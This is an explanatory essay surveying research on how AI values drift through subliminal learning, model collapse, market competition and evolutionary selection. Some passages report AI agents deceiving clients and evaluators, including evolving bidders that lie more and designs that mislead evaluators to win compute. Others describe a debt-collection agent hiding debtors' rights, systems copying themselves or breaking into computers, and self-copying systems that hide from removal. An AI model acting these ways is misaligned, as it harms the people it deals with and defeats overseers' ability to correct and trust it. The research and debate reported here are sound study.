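Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, they told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student then began naming owls as its favourite animal. Teachers could also pass on preferences through code and written reasoning.

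The effect can be very large. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. Preferences for politicians generally passed more strongly than those for animals. But Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the comparison students did, and a model from Mistral showed almost no effect.

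Abilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, which it did correctly 95% of the time. A student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated requests improved its counting accuracy from 27% to 60%. In other experiments, students picked up part of a teacher's hidden or rule-breaking behaviour.

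A student model doesn't always copy its teacher's traits exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes students that came to favour a colour related to their teacher's favourite. If values transfer the same way, a teacher's honesty could become a related trait in its student, such as bluntness.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Each of a network's parameters affects many of its outputs. Suppose one parameter in a model affects both how often the model writes the number 7 and how often it names owls as its favourite animal. When the parameter is zero, the model writes 7 for 10% of its numbers and names owls 5% of the time. Each unit increase in the parameter adds 2 percentage points to the share of 7s and 10 to the share of owls.

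An instruction to love owls raises the teacher's setting to one, so 12% of the numbers it writes are 7s. The student's setting starts at zero. The student can match the teacher's share of 7s by raising that setting to one, which also raises its preference for owls from 5% to 15%. In an unrelated model, the setting that controls 7s might be tied to oak trees instead, so that student would learn to write 12% 7s with no change in its preference for owls.

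Cloud and colleagues gave a more general argument. Call the shared starting parameters θ and the teacher's parameters θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. If training minimises the squared difference, one small step changes the student's parameters by

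ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it points towards the teacher. The result is η|JΔ|², which can't be negative because it contains a square. So a small step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. The argument needs a shared θ, since otherwise Δ isn't measured from where the student starts.

Much of the preference seems to pass through accidental connections between it and the numbers, rather than meaningful ones. A meaningful connection might be that a model that loves cats writes more 9s because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* by adding random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared. Noise should weaken meaningful associations, but it made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and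 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to a single pattern in the network's internal activity. When the researchers removed this pattern from the teacher while it wrote numbers, the students picked up almost none of the preference. The patterns were also specific to each model. Adding OLMo's own pattern for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

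A shared starting point turns out to be helpful rather than essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small Pythia models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the students that named the target animal with a higher probability than any comparison student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
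|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

For students that learn from a teacher's written numbers, the large effects therefore come mostly from shared parameters. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as developers often do in distillation, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, which a student can copy even if no animal appears in the text. In a version of this training that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the transfer dropped sharply when Tang and colleagues left out animal names.

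Subliminal preferences can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student with its usual opening instruction, which identifies it as Qwen. After training, the student named wolves about 50% of the time with that instruction but 13% without it, close to the 9% before training. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the parameters, so that limit probably depends on the training settings.

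A model gives up nothing by liking owls, so these experiments mostly concern what models say by default. They still matter for human values because the hidden channel passes on whatever traits the teacher has, including quirks from reinforcement learning. A developer who checks the training text for unwanted views could miss these traits, just as she could miss the political leanings in Liu and colleagues' distillation experiments.

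### A minority view under repeated copying

Copying can also lose traits. Suppose 5 of 100 documents on some question express a minority view. A model learns that proportion perfectly and writes 100 new documents, which become the only training text for the next model. Each later model is trained the same way, on the documents written by the one before it.

Each new set of 100 documents contains 5 minority documents on average, but the number varies by about 2 either way by chance. If it ever reaches zero, the view disappears for good, because later models have nothing to learn it from. The chance of this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in the first round and about 41% within ten rounds. The minority share averaged over many such chains stays at 5%, because the view grows in some of the chains where it survives. But if copying continues indefinitely, every chain ends with only one view, which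 is the majority view in 95% of chains and the minority view in the other 5%.

With 10,000 documents instead of 100, ten rounds would typically move the share by only 0.7 percentage points. Chance is therefore a danger mainly for views that few people write about. A small, consistent bias in copying is worse, because a larger body of text doesn't reduce it. Liu and colleagues found such a bias when supervised fine-tuning exaggerated the majority's share. Suppose that each model's odds of expressing the minority view are 20% lower than the odds in its training text. These are the shares after ten rounds:

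| Training text for each new model | Minority share after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0.6% |
| 20% fresh human text, 80% previous model's output | 2.8% |
| Half fresh human text, half previous model's output | 4.2% |
| The original human text plus equal batches from every model so far | 3.3% |

The fresh text stops the decline only if it still contains the view at its original 5%, and even then it doesn't restore the full share. In the 20% mix, the share settles at 2.8%, where each round's fresh text makes up for what the copying loses.

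When developers train models indiscriminately on model output, rare events disappear and the models' behaviour narrows, a problem researchers call model collapse. A survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this finding and reports a proof that keeping the original human text and adding to it, instead of replacing it, limits how far models drift. The survey also reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because a model can stop improving without drifting far from human text. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep and how the size of the training set changes.

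The likely harm to values is that they become narrower. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) points out that marginalised viewpoints and small dialects are already rare in training data, so a chain of models would lose them among the first. The later models could still write fluently, which would make the loss easy to overlook.

In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained image generators for six rounds on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and slightly distorted model output. Afterwards, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. If opinions behave like these images, a minority view might remain as common as ever in surveys after its best arguments have disappeared.

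Filtering synthetic data doesn't necessarily prevent the loss of rare cases. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) showed that choosing synthetic examples by how closely they resemble a narrow set of real ones speeds up that loss. A developer who keeps only text that reads like an encyclopedia article could discard many views that people mostly express in letters or forum posts.

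### How much text and research comes from models

Model-written text has spread quickly on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled over 5 million pages crawled since 2019 and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year over the previous two years. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected ones, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

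*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) gives an older and much lower estimate because it counts only sites that consist mostly of model-written text. These made up 4.3% of about 10,500 random sites crawled from 2020 to 2025, but about 10% of the sites Bing returned for how-to searches. People who use search engines may therefore read more model-written text than a random sample of the web would suggest.

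Neither figure measures the share of model-written text in training sets. Developers can keep old crawls, filter new ones and buy text that isn't on the open web. They also add synthetic text on purpose, and in four of the six K2 models it made up about 45% of the total. Old crawls preserve views people held before 2022, but views formed since then appear only in newer text, which is harder to separate from models' writing.

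Models are also doing more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This is the company's own measure, and it used its own models to rate the work. If those models overrate Claude's contributions, the figure is too high. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

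The index doesn't measure how much Claude influences the next model's values. A model that speeds up software barely affects those values, while one that writes example answers or grades honesty could affect them a great deal. Hanson expects AI systems to pass human traits on to the successors they help build. Subliminal learning shows that they could also pass on traits that neither they nor their developers intended to.

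People may have a permanent role in this work. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which standards and tasks keep changing, so an AI system becomes less useful unless people keep evaluating and updating it. The paper calculates that 5 to 7% of all labour would go into such work in the long run. But its economic model assumes that people supply the evaluations, whereas language models graded some of the answers for *Olmo 3* and talkie. If developers use such graders more widely, evaluation could remain necessary without giving people much influence over the next model's values.

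### The loop through people

Fresh human text protects a minority view only if its writers still hold it. Researchers who study cultural evolution divide cultural change into variation (new ideas appear), transmission (people pass them on) and selection (some spread more than others). Machines now take part in all three processes, and some researchers call the result machine culture.

Machines can add variation, as they did in the game of Go. People had played Go for thousands of years when a program that learned by playing millions of games against itself developed strategies that looked alien to experts. There is some evidence that human players have since changed how they play. But a Go player can find out whether a new strategy wins, while few moral or political ideas can be tested so clearly.

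People don't always keep what they learn from machines. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution* describes an experiment in which people copied an AI system's counterintuitive solution, which was better than their own, but the people who learned the task after them didn't keep it. A machine may have to teach such a strategy afresh each time, and a chatbot that millions of people consult can do that.

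Chatbots transmit ideas when they answer questions, and they can change what people believe. For example, conversations with talkie changed participants' views of people's morals in the past. But the study measured a belief about other people, immediately after the conversation, so it doesn't show that chatbots change people's own values or that any change lasts.

The evidence on writing is more direct, because the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted include human drafts that a model had revised. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to polish an angry letter about her landlord, and it makes the letter calmer and more balanced. If she posts the result, a later model may learn the chatbot's moderation as part of how tenants feel about landlords.

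Selection works through recommendation systems, which influence what people read and copy, and through people's choices among models. If these choices favour text that sounds like a chatbot, writers have a reason to sound like one even when they aren't using one.

In the example with 20% fresh human text, the minority view settled at 2.8% because 5% of people kept expressing it. If reading models' output made some of them drop the view, and its share of the fresh text fell to 4%, it would settle at about 2.2%. A developer who compared the models with current human writing would underestimate the loss, because the view would have become less common there too.

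## Why economic competition could shift the values of AI systems

Economic competition could make a value rarer among AI systems even if no company set out to remove it. If a system without that value earns more, customers and developers will use it more. A chain of models can also lose a minority view because each model copies the last one imperfectly, but nobody profits from that loss.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a detailed version of this argument, starting from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and web browsers, for example, meet them. People gave up Microsoft's Internet Explorer as it became slow and unreliable, and Microsoft built its successor on the same technology as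 Google's Chrome.

AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because companies sell models that behave differently, build new models from the parameters, data and methods of old ones, and run more copies of the more profitable models. Whether this changes the systems' values depends on which traits make models profitable and how faithfully developers copy those traits into new models.

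### The Price equation

Biologists use the Price equation to separate these two influences, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, takes it as the starting point for a model of AI evolution. In words, the change in a population's average trait is the change due to selection plus the change due to biased copying. In symbols,

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(z′ − z).

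Here z is the strength of the trait in one system, f is the number of copies that system leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. In the last term, z′ is the average strength of the trait among a system's copies, and E averages the difference between z′ and z, giving more weight to systems that leave more copies.

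Suppose companies hire AI agents to collect debts. Most of the agents tell a debtor when a debt is too old for a court to enforce, which costs their clients money. One variant, which starts with 1% of the market, doesn't tell debtors this. It recovers more money and so grows 5% faster than the others in each round of contract renewals.

The quiet variant starts with 1% of the market, so the ratio of its share to the rest is 1 to 99, and each round multiplies that ratio by 1.05. It reaches half the market when 1.05ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. After 188 rounds it has about 99%. If clients renew monthly, it reaches half the market in just under eight years, and if they renew weekly, in under two.

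In the equation, z is 1 for agents that warn debtors and 0 for agents that don't, so z̄ is the share that do. The selection term in the first round is −0.0005, which lowers that share by 0.05 percentage points. The same 5% advantage lowers it by 1.2 points per round when the market is evenly split, so the decline would be easy to miss for someone who looked only at the early rounds.

So far the copying term has been zero. Now suppose that updates also remove the warning from 1% of the honest agents' copies each round, perhaps because developers train the agents on how much money they recover. Even if the quiet variant had no commercial advantage, it would reach half the market in about 68 rounds. With the commercial advantage as well, it would take about 32.

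Developers can also bias the copying against the quiet variant, which omits the warning. If they find and correct 5% of its copies each round, it slowly disappears despite its advantage. They can therefore overcome a modest commercial pressure if they notice the missing warning and want to restore it.

### When the scruple pays

Customers, courts and insurers can reverse the selection itself. Suppose that the law requires the warning, and that when someone catches an agent leaving it out, fines and departing clients cost it half its business. The result depends on how often that happens:

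| Chance of getting caught each round | Quiet variant's growth compared with honest agents | Quiet variant's share after 94 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% faster | 50% |
| 5% | 2.4% faster | 8% |
| 10% | 0.25% slower | 0.8% |
| 20% | 5.5% slower | 0.005% |

At a 20% chance, honest agents that started with only 1% of the market would take half of it in about 81 rounds.

These forces protect different people. Clients will reward an agent for being honest with them, but they gain when it misleads debtors, who don't get to choose their collector. Courts can protect the debtors, but only if somebody can prove the harm. An insurer could act before anyone complains by charging the quiet variant a premium that cancels its 5% advantage, though it would have to be able to tell the two kinds of agent apart.

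All of them reward conduct that somebody can check. An agent that leaves out the warning only when the debtor seems unlikely to find out might never get caught. With a 3% advantage, it would still grow from 1% of the market to half in about 155 rounds. Penalties would have removed the agents that cheat clumsily without stopping those that cheat well.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish systems

Hendrycks expects competition to select for AI agents that have looser limits and are less altruistic. Companies will give their agents goals along with limits, and he compares an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is safe and useful, so it will usually do better. He expects companies to check their agents less as months pass without a mistake, and to give them larger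 and vaguer tasks because their rivals do. He also expects that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system's own information to spread, often at others' expense, whatever the system intends. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense, and an AI system that takes over someone's job often is too. Because the definition covers ordinary commercial success as well as deception and the pursuit of power, his conclusion is easier to support but less alarming than it sounds.

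Hendrycks's point that agents with fewer limits have a competitive advantage also has an exception. A firm may prefer to deal with an agent that can't break a contract, just as people lend more readily to someone who has put up a house as security. A limit can attract business that a freer agent would lose, but only if others can verify it. Otherwise, the freer agent keeps its advantage.

The same problem arises when people judge an AI system by how useful it seems. Harris models systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each lineage gets. If fooling the human evaluators adds to a system's success beyond what its real ability earns, the population evolves to be both capable and deceptive. Suppose evaluators give one design 8 points for its work, and another 6 points for its work plus 3 more because it misleads them about what it did. The second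 design gets more computing power because it scores 9, although its work is worse.

Harris suggests basing the allocation on performance at a well-defined computational task instead of on people's judgement. This would help only if the task were harder to game than the filters that agents got around in *K2-Horizon*. Evaluators would also learn little about an agent's kindness or candour from its success at such a task.

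Harris's mathematics also gives some reason for caution about Hendrycks's prediction. In his model, the success of an AI population need not rise over time, since a system can leave many successors that turn out badly. He proves that success approaches the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies. Without such conditions, nobody can assume that the most profitable design will win. The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any adjustment they make to people's behaviour.

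### Developers, buyers and institutions

Competition can change the values in use through developers' choices, through buyers' choices, and through a change in who does the choosing.

Developers train for what sells, so each new model differs from the last in a direction the company chose. This change falls under the copying term of the Price equation. Such training can erode a value without anyone rejecting it, as when training on general helpfulness made a model less likely to mention animals' suffering. It can also protect values, because public complaints give a company a strong reason to act. Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* notes that when chatbots encourage suicide or urge people to leave their spouses, companies hurry to update them. Companies have less reason to correct mild flattery, which draws fewer complaints and keeps customers coming back.

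Buyers choosing among the models on offer is selection in the strict sense, and it can change which values are common among the models in use without any retraining. For example, customers may move to a model that refuses fewer shady deals. Competing developers may then copy the methods used to make that model, so its leniency can spread faster than customers switch to it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to run. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, but also simply because the systems need their work and spending. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because many other people found it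 worthwhile to grow, ship and serve it, and because she earned the money to pay for it.

If AI systems do most of the work, companies and governments will depend less on people. Employers can ignore a strike when they don't need the strikers, and a boycott hurts less when the boycotters have little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, which would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to reverse these changes by voting.

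Values could shift this way even if no AI system sought power or disobeyed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. A purchasing agent could faithfully serve a company whose managers, suppliers and customers were mostly AI systems, and there would be no reason anywhere in the chain to check what people wanted.

In debt collection, the share of clients run by people could determine whether selection favors honest agents. Suppose human-run clients dislike complaints, so honest agents grow 3% faster per round among them, while AI-run clients consider only the money recovered, so honest agents grow 5% slower there. If people run 70% of the clients, honest agents gain about 0.6% per round overall. If people run 50%, honest agents lose about 1%. Honest agents start to lose ground when the human-run share falls below 62.5%,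 while people still make most of the decisions.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, through shares or government payments, but a shrinking part of the economy responds to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can outbid them. The milder outcome could be hard to notice, since incomes and output would keep rising.

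Retired people seem to be a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many states treat them well because they vote and own property. In Kulveit and colleagues' view, those rights are secure because the state still depends on everyone else's labour. They concede that it is hard to appreciate how much this dependence matters, because nobody has seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes their claim hard to test. The treatment of retired people does suggest that legal rights and ownership can protect people for some time after their labour stops being useful.

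Hanson would welcome much of the selection that worries Hendrycks and Kulveit, since he thinks competition could keep AI cultures adaptive.

### Breeding and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that the systems will therefore be selfish. They point out that friendly dogs meet the conditions too. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals because an animal that looks after itself leaves more offspring. When people choose which animals breed, the result depends on what those people want.

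Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. They say he shows that AI systems undergo natural selection in a minimal sense that includes breeding, but then predicts traits typical of blind selection. In their view, AI systems remain domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. They agree that it could be very dangerous if systems began copying themselves without supervision and so "go feral".

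In a market, many companies and users select AI systems without an overall plan, so competition might produce systems that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond with two counterexamples, aviation and nuclear power. Airlines have competed fiercely while flying became much safer, because passengers and regulators demand safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competing suppliers would cut corners, but it became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy generated. Some analysts now think its safety rules are too strict.

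These cases show that competition doesn't always erode safety, but they are unusually favourable. A plane crash is visible, investigators can usually find its cause, and the victims include the airline's own customers. But a debtor who never hears that her debt is too old to enforce may not know that anyone has wronged her. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulators can plan for a reactor's few well-understood ways of failing, whereas a general AI system can do harm in many ways and its developers often can't explain its behaviour. They compare these developers to plant breeders before genetics, whose new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

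As they acknowledge, a domesticated AI system isn't necessarily safe. People breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds the example of tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He attributes such harm to the people who sought the profit and sees no need to explain it by evolution.

That argument works well against the claim that AI systems will evolve a drive to dominate, but poorly against the worry that competition will remove inherited values. The quiet debt collector is fully domesticated, because its developer chose to release it, its clients chose to hire it, and it would accept being switched off. But it has lost a scruple that most people would want a debt collector to have.

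### The dispute over when uncontrolled evolution could begin

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without people directing it. They warn that AI systems capable of full Darwinian evolution may emerge soon.

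Müller and colleagues think comparing AI systems to livestock is misleading. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. But according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they expect selection for intelligence to make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control. However, a chess program only chooses moves, while companies want agents that can write code, use accounts and deal with people, and those abilities would help a system that tried to escape.

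The two sides also disagree about openly released models, which anyone can copy and modify. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that so many independent users look more like an ecology than like husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that varied tastes should push AI systems in many directions. Varied tastes have less of this effect if users share one strong interest. Debt-collection clients, for example, may disagree about an agent's tone of voice but all prefer the agent that brings in more money.

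Boudry and the biologists mostly agree about what would happen after an escape. Imperfect attempts to remove self-copying systems would favour those hardest to remove, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 such systems are good at hiding, and that each sweep deletes 95% of the ordinary ones and half of the hiders. One sweep raises the hiders' share from 1% to 9%, and a second raises it to 50%. Only about five systems are left, but if they copy themselves, the next population will be much harder to clear. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI systems helping the defenders. Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or at least dominate humans.

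Boudry disagrees most sharply with Müller and colleagues over timing. Müller and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps the useful versions, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that its designers chose the coding tests that determine which versions reproduce, so this is still selective breeding. He also says that for deception to evolve, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, whereas developers now retrain models that deceive.

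Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure, but a million tasks in use would produce about ten disasters. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by breaking into other computers. They admit that evolution didn't produce this ability, but argue that the ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible, and that governments should act before it is certain when this could happen.

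These experiments weaken the claim that feral AI is a remote prospect, but they don't show that it has begun. A system that can copy itself once may still fail at finding money and computers, avoiding removal, or passing on useful changes for many generations.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) also counts Ramsey and Tao's *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (2026) among the warnings about uncontrolled AI evolution. In their title, Ramsey and Tao reject the focus on selfishness that Hendrycks and Boudry share.

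### What would count against each side

If Hendrycks is right, loosely limited systems will gain ground wherever competition is strong, and companies will supervise their agents less over time. It would count against his argument if tightly limited systems kept their market share through years of fierce competition. The best test would be in markets where clients profit from misconduct that outsiders rarely detect, because in other markets both Hendrycks and his critics expect good behaviour to be profitable. Experiments with competing agents can test parts of this prediction on a small scale.

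Boudry and Friederich predict that market selection won't give AI systems a drive for dominance as long as people control their copying. A steady rise in deception or resistance to shutdown over many releases, despite developers' efforts to select against it, would be strong evidence against this prediction. The prediction is compatible with widespread flattery or addictive design, since people can select for those traits, and therefore with a large loss of human values.

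Müller and colleagues predict that control will become harder as breeders select for intelligence. It would count against this prediction if developers produced much more capable systems for many generations and found them no harder to correct or contain. Their warning that uncontrolled evolution may come "soon" is harder to test, because a few years without it would still be consistent with the warning. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds for deciding when a deployment has become able to evolve. They would assess the whole system around a model, including how it copies itself and passes on changes, which tests of the model alone could miss.

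Kulveit and colleagues predict that as institutions come to need people less, they will serve them less well. The best evidence against this would be a country where wages had shrunk to a small part of national income but ordinary people had kept their political influence and command of resources for decades. No country has yet been in that position. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that losing these would be effectively irreversible, waiting for a decisive test would be a bad way to settle the question.

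## Simulated markets in which AI agents compete

Researchers can test parts of the evolutionary argument by running a small simulated market of AI agents for a few dozen rounds. The experiments so far differ in what competition changes. In some, it changes an agent's instructions, which a developer could easily replace. In another, it changes the model's parameters, so the effect can persist under new instructions. When both stay fixed, the agent only adjusts its strategy in response to the market.

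### Selection among instructions

Pilgrim and colleagues ran the closest test of selection without planning. Each run began with 20 agents. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before a task. In each round, all 20 got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong.

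In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's instructions "with variation". They also ran a neutral version with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen ones. These are the averages over ten runs of 25 rounds each:

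| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The later instructions included "Double-check your calculations" where errors cost money, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens cost money.

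The agents couldn't have planned this, because nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt, and they had no feedback or memory of earlier rounds. Claude didn't know the rule either when it rewrote the instructions. The wordy agents ran out of money. An agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote fewer than 100 could continue indefinitely. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

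The neutral version shows the effect of rewriting without selection. Accuracy also rose in that version, but with only ten runs the rise wasn't statistically significant. Claude may still tend to write more elaborate instructions with each rewrite, which would explain some of the rise to 94%. The fall to 10% is stronger evidence of selection because any such tendency would have worked against it.

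### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though it had no price there. Accuracy and output length share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Claude multiplies large numbers much more reliably when it writes out the steps. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and about as strong in the neutral version, so the link comes from the model rather than from what the market rewards.

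If every ten extra tokens go with two more percentage points of accuracy, selection that shortens the average answer by 150 tokens will lower accuracy by about 30 points, close to the 27 that Pilgrim and colleagues observed. In the Price equation, accuracy has a negative covariance with the number of copies an agent leaves, because the agents that leave the most copies give short answers, which tend to be less accurate.

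Companies pay for tokens, and acting on a value often uses more of them. A debt-collection agent that spends 40 extra tokens explaining a debtor's rights costs slightly more to run than one that doesn't, so competition to cut costs could remove the explanation even if no client objected to it. Competition can also protect a value that is correlated with something clients pay for. If the instructions that make agents check their sums also make them admit mistakes, a market that pays for accuracy will also favour candour. Developers would have to measure these correlations, since few are as well known as the one between showing working and accuracy.

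### Agents that revise their own strategies

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the agents knew they were competing. Two of them bid for a job, and GPT-4o, playing the client, chose between them using only what they said. In one of the 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise to meet both the budget and the deadline.

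After a session, one bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%, although its instructions hadn't given it permission to deceive. Both rates also rose for the five other models.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once everybody uses it, but a single revision by one bidder can't establish that. The agents also told at least one lie in 84% to 94% of sessions before they had revised anything, so the experiment mostly shows existing deception increasing rather than honest agents becoming dishonest.

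Agents told to win honestly could also succeed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under this instruction in a smaller test. But by the researchers' count, it made more false claims per session, in fewer turns, than agents that had reflected freely, so it is unclear whether it won those contracts by being honest.

Competition led cooperation to spread in an older experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Twelve agents played a game in which a donor gives up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. Everyone gains if all donors give, but each donor does better in the short run by keeping everything. No two agents met twice, so giving could benefit a donor only through its reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had last given and how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved.

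In Vallinder and Hughes's simulation, the richer half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. Small differences in initial generosity may have had a large effect. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, first-generation donors gave 50% to 54% of what they had, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes didn't run a version without selection for wealth, so they couldn't rule out that Claude's new strategies would have become more generous each generation anyway.

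### Training on customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had small Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who chose between two messages on the same subject. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained each model to predict the audience's comments.

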